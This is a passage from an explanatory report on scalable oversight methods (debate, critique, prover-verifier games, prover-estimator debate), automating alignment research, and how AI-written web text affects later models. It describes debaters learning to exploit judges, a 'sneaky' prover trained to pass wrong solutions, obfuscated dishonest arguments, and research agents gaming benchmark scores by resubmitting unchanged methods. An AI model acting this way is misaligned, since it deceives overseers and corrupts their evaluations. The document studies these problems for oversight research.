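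Combining verdicts helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and gave confident ones more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them. Letting judges discuss a debate did not help. Across individual judges and discussion groups, 61% of verdicts were right, compared with 74% of those with a stated confidence of at least 75 out of 100. A developer could therefore train on more accurate verdicts by using only the confident ones, but this would leave out the questions that people find hardest.

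Consultancy is also an easy baseline to beat, because current models are right far more than half the time. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) made the test more realistic by telling participants that the AI system was usually right. In their first study, 192 people discussed questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban with a 2023 version of GPT-3.5, whose own answers were right 75% of the time. Half the participants first read a short argument for each answer, much like a one-round debate. They got 73% of the questions right, and the others 69%. That difference could be due to chance, though the arguments did help on questions the model got wrong.

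Participants would have scored higher by always agreeing with the model, but their d′ would then have been zero. They reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases in which the model's answer was wrong. Together with their overall accuracy of 71%, this implies that they accepted about 82% of its right answers and 63% of its wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.6. In 20 of the 72 cases, the chatbot helped by arguing for the right answer during the conversation. Even so, people who are less accurate than a model can provide useful evidence about its mistakes.

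More time and a checklist did not help in Recchia and colleagues' second study. After seeing an answer from GPT-4, 106 freelancers had about 20 minutes to research each of 48 questions online. Half of them also received a checklist written by GPT-4. Those with the checklist got 73% right and the others 74%, again no better than accepting every answer. After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

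Delivery can also sway debate judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, showed 369 people debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side's arguments used a rhetorical device, such as jargon, extra length or logical fallacies. The side with the device gained 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers kept only the versions that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary debates may be less affected. But a model trained to win debates would tend to find such devices. If both debaters used them equally well, much of the effect should cancel out.

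Judges identified the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, but 41% when it spoke second. The order was the same in every version of a given story, and there were only four stories, so the difference may be due to some stories being harder. The two figures average 52%, which suggests that these judges could barely identify the culprit. Judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest.

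Peer reviewers' failure to notice planted errors is only weak evidence against debate, because a debate judge doesn't have to find errors. The arena votes for longer answers are more relevant, because the judge has to compare arguments without being misled by cues such as length.

People could judge only a small share of the debates that training would require, so developers would probably use AI judges for the rest. In Carro and colleagues' tests, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes training with an AI judge in which one model writes a solution, a second criticizes it and the first replies. Carro and colleagues call this the first evidence that debate training reduces *reward hacking*, where a model exploits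 flaws in its grader. In another 2026 experiment they cite, debaters still learned to exploit the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best, but all four succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

### Critique

Critique is simpler than debate, because one model lists possible errors in another's answer and a person decides which are real. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a critic called CriticGPT from one of OpenAI's GPT-4 models:

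1. Contractors added subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug.
2. Models wrote several critiques of the altered code.
3. The contractors, who knew where the bugs were, rated the critiques.
4. A reward model learned to predict the ratings, and the critic learned to score well with it.

The first step addresses a weakness of ordinary preference data, which is that raters may have to rely on how convincing a critique sounds. A rater who already knows about the bug can check whether the critique found it.

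CriticGPT caught substantially more of the added bugs than contractors did. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and typically spent about 50 minutes on a review. When ChatGPT had made the errors itself, raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, much more often than people did. Critics that made more claims caught more real bugs but also reported more false ones. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments and deleted the bad ones caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone. They reported fewer false bugs than CriticGPT, but more than contractors working without it.

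An invented example shows why a critic can help a weak reviewer. Suppose a reviewer working alone finds 30% of bugs. A critic points out 80% of them, and the reviewer recognizes three-quarters of those as real. The reviewer also finds 30% of the bugs the critic missed. The share caught is then

0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 66%

Suppose the critic also reports a nonexistent bug in half of all correct programs, and the reviewer believes one in five of these false reports. The reviewer would then wrongly fault 10% of the correct programs. The critic is worth using only if the reviewer can usually tell real bugs from false ones.

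McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, contractors who read its critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second contractors lowered the ratings of "flawless" answers that much only 6% of the time. The comparison probably overstates how much the critic helps, since the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem, and some contractors may have believed a problem the critic invented.

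The programs were short, and McAleese and colleagues did not test whether models trained on the improved ratings would write better code. In Kim, Yoon and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2's criticisms were mostly correct, so newer critics seem more reliable.

Critique only requires a person who can check a specific objection once somebody has raised it, so many failures of unaided evaluators matter less here. Reviewers who let invented references through could have caught them with a quick search if a critic had told them where to look. But a critic can't help people who don't check, and Search Arena's voters apparently didn't.

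### Training models to write answers that people can check

A developer can also train the first model to make its errors easier to see. In a *prover-verifier game*, one model (the prover) writes solutions and a weaker model (the verifier) learns to predict whether they are correct. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tested a version with two kinds of prover. A "helpful" prover earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and a "sneaky" prover earned them for wrong solutions that convinced it. The verifier then trained on solutions from both, so it learned to recognise the sneaky prover's convincing errors, and the helpful prover had to write solutions that the improved verifier could follow.

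The test used school mathematics problems with known answers. As training went on, people with limited time to check solutions became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's and less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's. Training a prover to convince a checker can therefore make its work easier or harder to judge, depending on whether only correct work earns the reward.

The method needs known answers during training, so a developer would have to rely on the clear style carrying over to problems whose answers are unknown. People must still read and follow the solution, so the failures of unaided evaluators count against this approach more directly than against debate or critique.

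### Flaws that nobody can locate

Debate can fail even with an ideal judge. In the *obfuscated arguments problem*, a dishonest debater builds a long argument with a flaw that both sides know exists but neither can find.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is really the product of two very large primes. Both debaters know from a fast test that the number has factors, but no publicly known method could find them in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into eight ranges and claims that none contains an actual factor.

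The honest debater knows that at least one of the eight claims is false but not which. If exactly one is false, a random challenge has a one-in-eight chance of hitting it. The dishonest debater then divides the challenged claim's range into eight again, and after three rounds the chance of having picked the false claim every time is one in 512. The honest debater will almost certainly challenge a true claim and lose. The judge could run the fast test too, so this example stands in for harder cases in which the debaters know of a flaw but can't demonstrate it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that arguments of this kind arose without prompting in a 2020 experiment.

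*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes a protocol in which an honest debater with limited computing power can always win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the protocol's drawback is that debaters must write out the full argument in a form people could check, which gives up the advantage of looking at only one small part.

Their own method, prover-estimator debate, keeps that advantage:

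1. The *prover* answers the question, and the *estimator* gives the probability that the answer is "yes".
2. The prover splits the problem into smaller claims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each claim.
4. The prover picks a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong.
5. The prover says whether that probability is too high or too low, and the two repeat the process with this claim until it is small enough for a person to judge.

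In each round, the prover gains if the estimator's new probabilities conflict with the earlier probability in the direction the prover predicted, and loses if they conflict in the other direction. In the last round, the person's verdict replaces the new probabilities.

In the example, the estimator can give each of the eight claims a one-in-eight chance of being false. The prover can't locate the false one either, so it will probably pick a true one, where the estimator's probability is off by only an eighth. If the same thing happens in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1/64. The prover gains almost nothing from a hidden flaw, because it now has to identify a specific mistake by the estimator.

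Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about this game. First, an estimator with somewhat more computing power than a dishonest prover can keep the prover from profiting by obfuscation, on average. Second, an honest prover can win against any estimator, but only with a *stable* argument, one that doesn't collapse if a few of its parts are slightly doubtful. More precisely, if each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability

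ρ × ε

of changing, for some fairly small number ρ.

Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, and the conclusion is whatever most studies show. One-sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, and ρ is 4. If an argument instead needs all eight of its claims to be true, a single error is enough to break it, and ρ is 8. The honest prover's guaranteed average reward is

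1 ÷ ρ^(d + 1)

where d is the number of times the debaters split the problem. With three splits, the guarantee is 1/256 for the drug argument and 1/4,096 for the fragile one. The method may therefore reject a correct argument if nobody can find a stable version of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this cost because the protocol can't distinguish such arguments from false ones.

The first guarantee also requires a lot of computation, because the estimator's computing needs grow with 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims in each split. That factor is 64 for two claims but about 17 million for eight, so the prover has to split problems into only a few parts at a time. The theorem also assumes that an honest prover can answer every smaller claim it makes and that the person's final verdict is right. In an earlier version of the paper, the definition of stability caused an error in the main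 theorem. Three of the authors found the error, and the July 2026 version contains their correction.

Prover-estimator debate requires less of people than the other aids do. They never have to follow a long argument, so their failures with long papers and programs are weak evidence of how well it works. Their mistakes on small questions do matter, since the proof does not account for them.

### AI safety research as the hard case

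AI safety research, also called alignment research, seeks ways to make AI systems behave as intended and to check whether they do. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, considers what might stop AI systems from safely taking over this work and treats evaluation as a central obstacle. Most real evaluations examine both the output, such as a paper, and the process behind it, such as the AI system that wrote the paper and how its developer trained it.

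Carlsmith thinks people can evaluate much of AI safety research reasonably well, because experiments provide feedback and formal methods can prove some results. The rest, which Carlsmith calls conceptual research, is harder to evaluate in these ways. Carlsmith proposes automating the easier kind first and using what it produces to help automate conceptual research. In a comment on LessWrong, Carlsmith adds that human evaluation has a decent record in fields such as biology and physics, and that this record is better than the one in philosophy. Other sciences also face problems with evaluating AI work, so many people outside AI safety will have reasons to solve them.

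Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, are less optimistic, even about AI systems that aren't trying to sabotage the research. They point out that the experiments also depend on hard judgements. Researchers can't safely give a possibly dangerous model the chance to cause a disaster and see what it does, so they have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge what the results imply. In most sciences, later work exposes errors in such judgements, but here an error might come to light only after a developer has released the model.

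Researchers also have to combine many results into one verdict about a model, which is difficult when the results share weaknesses. Suppose five studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly suggesting that a model is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is one in 100,000. But if there is a 5% chance that a shared false assumption makes all five wrong, that chance is at least 5%. Bowkis and colleagues expect research by AI agents to share more errors, because the agents have the same training and often the same underlying model. They also say that existing forms of debate do not solve this problem well.

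Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested AI agents on problems with measurable results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to reduce ten known failures in small models, including deception, sycophancy and making up facts. Five agents at a time worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour, saw its score and tried again.

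For each of three to five benchmarks, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(result after training − result before) ÷ (perfect result − result before)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. A method that scores 50%, 50% and 0% on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 33% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent could not do well by fixing only part of a problem.

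The agents' leading methods also reduced all ten failures on benchmarks the agents had not seen. Twenty-eight experienced researchers proposed ideas for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. The comparison therefore shows what fast trial and error can achieve, not that the agents had better initial ideas. Still, starting agents from a researcher's idea did not improve their results.

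The agents could work this way because people had already decided what to measure and built the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues list as a limitation that an agent has no score to improve if nobody has thought of a failure or it is too rare to appear in tests. They also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Even though the scores and rules were clear, their monitor found cheating in 2.4% of attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

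Somebody still has to turn a vague worry into something measurable and decide whether the measurement captures it. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) regards this as the main bottleneck and wrote in March that AI was unlikely to replace human judgement in this work within 18 months. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* also disputes the assumption that alignment research will speed up in step with AI capabilities. The models' weak results on TASTE fit this view.

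Debate or critique might help people judge whether a safety test measures the right thing, but it would be hard to find out. The trials with human judges measured accuracy on questions with known answers, and researchers often don't have a known answer to this one.

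## What future models learn from a record that contains plausible errors

Evaluators also decide what stays in the knowledge commons, from which later models learn. Errors can enter the commons, people can contribute less to it, and models can degrade when developers train them on other models' output. These harms can occur separately, though people who worry about the commons often conflate them. For example, a forum could lose most of its contributors without gaining any errors, and a model could degrade after training on AI text in which every sentence was true.

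### How filters and corrections change the share of errors

A referee, editor or moderator acts as a filter on what enters the record. The effect is easiest to calculate in odds, the number of wrong items for each correct one:

odds of error after the filter = odds before × false acceptance rate ÷ hit rate

The baseline judge from the earlier examples accepts 30% of wrong items and 90% of correct ones, which cuts the odds that an item is wrong to a third of what they were. If 20% of submissions are wrong, the odds fall from 1 to 4 to 1 to 12, and 7.7% of accepted items are wrong. A judge who accepts wrong and correct items at the same rate leaves the odds unchanged, no matter how many submissions the judge rejects. A judge who finds errors more convincing than correct work leaves a larger share of errors in the record than having no filter would.

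A second filter as good as the first would cut the odds of an error to a ninth of their original level, but only if it caught different errors. Some real filters are much weaker. arXiv's moderators let through an estimated 78.8% of invented references and roughly 94% of genuine ones, which lowers the odds that a reference is invented by only about a sixth.

Errors also leave the record when somebody corrects them. Suppose an encyclopedia has 1,000 articles, 50 of them wrong, and volunteers fix a tenth of the errors each year. The table shows what happens after a year of new articles.

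| New articles accepted | Share of new articles that are wrong | Wrong articles after a year | Share of all articles that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.7% | 53 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 12.2% | 57 | 5.2% |
| 300 | 7.7% | 68 | 5.2% |

In the first row, the encyclopedia gains errors but still becomes more reliable on average. In the second, a less discerning judge lets in more errors and the average gets worse. In the third, the judge is as good as in the first, but the volunteers can't keep up with the volume. The share of errors in the record rises only if the error rate among new articles is higher than

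existing error rate × (1 + correction rate × existing articles ÷ new articles)

This threshold is 10% with 100 new articles and 6.7% with 300. Corrections can be much slower than in the example. Publishers had acted on fewer than 2% of the biomedical papers in which Topaz and colleagues found invented references.

### How much of the web AI now writes

Most web pages are published without independent review. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of the web contains text that a language model wrote or edited. Their sample of 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, covered January 2019 to August 2026. They ran two AI detectors on the pages and corrected for the detectors' mistakes, partly by checking how often each one flagged pages from before 2022, when there was little AI text.

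By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained AI text. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that.

Higher figures usually refer to new pages, whereas Visokay and colleagues counted every page in each snapshot of the archive. *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a study of websites dominated by machine-generated text, cites a 2025 analysis by the company Ahrefs, which estimated that 74% of new pages had some AI content. Visokay and colleagues also cite a finding by the company Graphite that the AI share of new English-language articles was roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026. The overall share can keep rising even if the share among new pages is stable, because new pages are being added to a web that was written almost entirely by humans.

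AI text is less common on the sites that others link to most. It appeared on 11.6% of pages in the best-connected group, a few hundred domains such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% of pages in the least-connected group, which includes small businesses and personal sites. Government and university sites also had less of it than commercial sites. A developer who favors well-connected sites will therefore collect less AI text than one who takes pages at random.

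These figures don't measure errors. A page counts as AI text even if its author only had a chatbot fix the grammar. In an invented example, 8% of human pages contain a serious error, and 24% of all web pages are AI text. If 20% of the AI pages contain a serious error, the rate for the whole web is 10.9%. If only 4% do, it is 7.0%, lower than the 8% before AI. Better models could therefore lower the web's error rate even as they write more of it.

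AI text can also reach readers without entering training data, because chatbots search the web. For *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Allaham and Diakopoulos asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Of the sources the chatbots cited, a detector classified about 16% as AI-generated. Allaham and Diakopoulos did not check whether those sources were accurate, and they acknowledge that AI text need not be low quality. But they cite earlier research in which reputable news sites blocked AI crawlers more often than sites with misinformation did, which could leave chatbots with worse sources to choose from.

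### How models degrade on their own output

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied the most extreme version of this loop:

1. A developer trains a model on human data.
2. The model generates a new dataset.
3. The developer trains the next model on that dataset.
4. The process repeats.

The resulting decline is called *model collapse*. In the early stage, the models lose information about rare cases, the "tails" of the data. In the late stage, their output barely resembles the original data and has much less variety.

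The main cause is that any dataset is finite. Suppose one text in 1,000 mentions a certain rare disease, and a model that has learned this perfectly generates 1,000 texts. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is

(1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 37%

If a training dataset doesn't mention a disease, the next model never learns about it and can't pass it on. Even if the dataset happens to mention the disease three times, later rounds can still lose it, and nothing in the loop can restore it. A model too simple to represent the data, or an imperfect training method, can add further errors.

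Shumailov and colleagues tested how training on model output affects OPT-125m, a very small language model from Meta. They measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Training on Wikipedia text lowered it from 115 to 34. When they then trained each new model only on its predecessor's output, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. The damage was minor when they mixed in a random 10% of the original data each time.

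In these experiments, later models also began to produce text that the first model would never have produced, because they had learned from their predecessors' mistakes. This result is the closest to the fear about plausible errors. But perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, not whether what it writes is true. The main cause of collapse is that generated text leaves things out, which would happen even if every text were correct.

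### Adding AI text to human text

Developers normally keep their old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing the data in each round with adding to it. They trained small language models (9 million to 125 million parameters) on a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote as many stories as the original collection contained, and the next model learned either from only those new stories or from all the stories so far.

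When new data replaced old data, the models got worse each round, and by the eighth round one was writing phrases such as "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". When new data were added to the old data instead, the models did as well as before or slightly better. The larger amount of data only partly explains this, because the models still got worse, though more slowly, when a growing number of new stories replaced the old ones.

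Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with a much simpler model, which fits a straight line to noisy data. Every round adds the same amount of error with replacement, but with accumulation round i adds only about 1/i² as much, because the new data are a shrinking share of the total and so change the model less. The table gives the total error relative to the first model's.

| Training data | Total error after n rounds | 10 rounds | 100 rounds |
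|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the old data | n | 10 | 100 |
| Replace it with ever more new data | 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Add new data to the old | 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/n² | 1.55 | 1.63 |

The last sum never exceeds 1.65, however many rounds there are. The middle one grows without limit, but very slowly.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories in the original collection, so the protection came from keeping a fixed set of good data, whether or not people had written it. But in a test with pictures of faces, models trained on accumulated data still got slowly worse and stopped generating details such as glasses.

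Researchers still disagree about whether results like these count as collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers. One definition covers any loss of quality compared with training on real data, while another requires the error to grow without limit. In one experiment with generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids it.

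Schaeffer, who also worked on the accumulation study, concludes with his colleagues that the most alarming predictions depend on the unrealistic assumption that developers delete their human data. They do take the loss of rare data seriously. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) adds that accumulation can still produce a worse model than real data alone would. According to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), a model trained only on another model's output can avoid collapse if that other model had stable sources.

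### When people choose what the next model learns

In all of these experiments, each model learned from whatever the last one produced, but people usually choose what to post on the web. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out the effect of this selection in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. Their example is Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures for each request. The user picks a favourite to enlarge, and the public dataset JourneyDB contains only these favourites.

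In their model, each round works like this:

1. The current model generates K outputs.
2. A person picks one. The chance of picking output k is e^r(k) ÷ (e^r(1) + … + e^r(K)), where r is how much people like an output. With two outputs, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.
3. The next model learns to produce outputs like the ones people picked.

If people choose from a large number of outputs, the share of each kind of output changes by a simple rule:

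next share = current share × e^r ÷ average of e^r

Ferbach and colleagues prove that average appeal, measured as e^r, rises every round as long as outputs differ in appeal, and rises faster the more they differ. Eventually the model produces only the outputs people like best. With large K, t rounds have the same effect as RLHF with a penalty of strength 1/t for moving away from the original model. So a developer who trains on popular AI output collected from the web is also training on human preferences, even without building a reward model.

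Whether this makes the output more or less correct depends on what people prefer. If they post only code that ran properly, the same proof implies that models will get better at writing code that runs. If they prefer correct answers among equally polished ones, correctness will rise along with polish. But correctness can fall when a wrong answer is more appealing than the right one.

In the earlier case, an honest answer scores 1.0 and a confident wrong one scores 1.5. Each round multiplies the odds of an honest answer by e^−0.5, or about 0.61. The next table starts with 90% honest answers and assumes that people choose from many outputs. In the last column, half of each round's training data is a fixed reference set with 90% honest answers.

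| Round | Honest answers, selected output only | Honest answers, half reference data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 85% | 87% |
| 5 | 42% | 82% |
| 10 | 6% | 81% |

Reference data stop the confident answer from taking over, but they don't remove the pull towards it. Ferbach and colleagues prove both points more generally. Even with reference data, average appeal ends up higher than it started. But if people choose from K outputs at a time and the selected ones make up less than 1/K of the training data, the model can drift only a limited distance from the reference data. For example, if people choose from four outputs and the selected ones make up 10% of the data, the reasoning behind the proof implies that no kind of output can become more than 1.5 times as common as in the reference set. An error found in 10% of reference answers could therefore reach 15% at most.

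They tested this on small pictures of ten kinds of object, such as airplanes and ships. In one test, software selected the pictures, favoring those that an image classifier labeled with higher confidence. This reward resembles plausibility more than correctness. Confidence rose over ten rounds, but some kinds of object crowded out others, even though the reward did not specify any kind. When real pictures made up two-thirds of the data, the proportions of each kind stayed roughly even and confidence still rose.

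The proofs assume that everyone has the same fixed taste and that each model perfectly reproduces what people selected. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets tastes change as people get used to what models produce, so the target can drift. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data did not protect a model when someone selected outputs to do harm.

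More importantly, the protection from mixing in real data depends on that data staying the same. If a developer uses a fresh copy of the web each year as "real" data, that copy already contains earlier models' popular answers. Real data can also contain human errors, which mixing preserves.

### Fewer questions in public

New human text would help keep the reference data fresh, but some of its sources are shrinking. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) reports the number of new questions on Stack Overflow, using the site's public database.

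| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

Questions on Stack Overflow had already fallen by almost half before ChatGPT, and many programmers blame the site's habit of closing questions and its harsh tone with beginners. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) tries to separate ChatGPT's effect from this decline by comparing Stack Overflow with similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. An early version of the study, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), used Russian and Chinese programming forums, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less capable. It estimated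 that ChatGPT had reduced weekly posts by 16%. The figure usually cited from the published study is 25%. Both estimates cover only the first months after ChatGPT's release, and activity has fallen much further since.

The loss may matter less if the missing questions are ones the site had already answered. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an AI system to classify 54,600 Python programming questions by difficulty. In the three years after ChatGPT's release, basic questions fell from about a third of the total to 6.7%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%. The basic questions disappeared mainly from topics the site already covered well.

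But these are shares of a total that was falling sharply. If the Python shares held for the whole site, advanced questions on Stack Overflow also fell by about 86%, from about 16,000 a month to about 2,200.

Experienced members are also leaving. A University of Auckland study of 24,304 contributors found that those with high reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026).

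Stack Overflow disputes that its site is dying. In a statement reproduced in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company says that developers now ask more advanced questions and visit to verify AI answers, and that its content still helps to train models. It has an interest in this view because it sells services to AI developers and businesses. Its old answers do remain available for training, but they can't cover software that didn't exist when people wrote them.

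There is less evidence about other sites. *Coding Alone?* reports that people's output on GitHub, where programmers share code, has become less closely tied to how much they take part in public reviews and discussions. A 2025 study by Lyu and colleagues found that people read and wrote less on Wikipedia about subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute.

When people move from a forum to a chatbot, the record loses corrections as well as answers. KIberblick points out that a reader of an old Stack Overflow thread could see objections and comments that a solution no longer worked in newer versions. A wrong answer in a private chat reaches only one person and doesn't enter the record, but a user who discovers the mistake has nowhere obvious to report it. In the encyclopedia example, this amounts to a lower correction rate.

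### Can accurate AI erode shared knowledge?

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, have built an economic model in which shared knowledge can disappear without any AI errors entering the record. The argument runs as follows:

1. A good decision needs *general* knowledge, such as how bonds work, and *specific* knowledge, such as how much risk a particular investor can bear.
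2. People who make the effort to learn usually acquire both, and what they learn about the general subject also helps others.
3. An AI adviser supplies the specific part, so its users have less reason to make the effort.
4. Each person is better off, but the community's stock of general knowledge grows more slowly or shrinks.
5. With less general knowledge to build on, effort pays off less, so people learn even less.

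If people's effort to learn responds strongly enough to incentives and the AI is accurate enough, this cycle continues until no general knowledge remains. Moderately accurate advice leaves people a reason to learn, so in this model welfare can be highest when the AI is less accurate than it could be. A summary by the MIT Stone Center describes a two-stage remedy: a temporary ban on AI agents while the stock of knowledge recovers, then a permanent cap on their accuracy. Better ways of pooling what people learn always help in the model, so they need no cap.

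*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) criticises the assumptions of the model by Acemoglu and colleagues. The model's result depends on how strongly effort responds to AI advice, which nobody has measured. The main version also assumes that AI can't produce general knowledge, which looks doubtful after a year in which AI systems proved new mathematical theorems. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider an extension in which AI generates some general knowledge. In that version, a collapse is still possible unless AI can fully replace human effort, but some knowledge survives.

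The model is therefore more useful as a warning about incentives than as a forecast. It also shows that more accurate AI answers would not address every threat to the commons, and could make this one worse.

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models AI systems that learn from a community and feed what they learn back to it. In the model, if such a system updates too quickly, no way of weighting its sources reliably improves what people learn. Separate systems for separate topics do better than a single system for everything.

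### Filtering, correction and better models

Developers don't have to train on everything they collect. Schaeffer and colleagues expect ordinary data selection to prevent the worst forms of collapse, and developers can also keep copies of the web from before ChatGPT. But the same odds formula applies to a developer's filter as to an editor's. A filter that removes spam and garbled text will do little about well-written pages with false claims, because it accepts them at about the same rate as true ones. A filter that removes AI text would also throw out correct AI pages and keep wrong human ones.

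Checking claims against sources would work better, and AI systems have become fairly good at finding some kinds of error in papers. In the encyclopedia example, tripling the correction rate to 30% would lower the share of wrong articles from 5.2% to 4.5% in the busiest case, with 300 new articles a year. Somebody would still have to check that the corrections were right.

Between 2022 and 2026, the AI share of the web rose from almost nothing to about a quarter, while models went from failing at much school mathematics to proving research theorems. This is strong evidence against the prediction that even a little AI text in the training data would make later models collapse. But the AI text may still have done modest harm, hidden by the gains from more computing power, better data selection and verifiable rewards.

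Any loss of accuracy from training on AI errors would probably be hardest to see in obscure facts. If 76 human pages give the right date for a famous battle and 24 AI pages give the same wrong one, the right date will still appear about three times as often in the training data. If three human pages mention a minor battle and 20 AI pages repeat one model's guess about its date, a wrong guess will be the most common date. Kalai and colleagues argue that models are already prone to err on facts that appear only once in their training data. Human mistakes about the minor battle would tend to differ from one another, but copies of one model's guess would agree, so a filter that looks for agreement between pages would favor the error.
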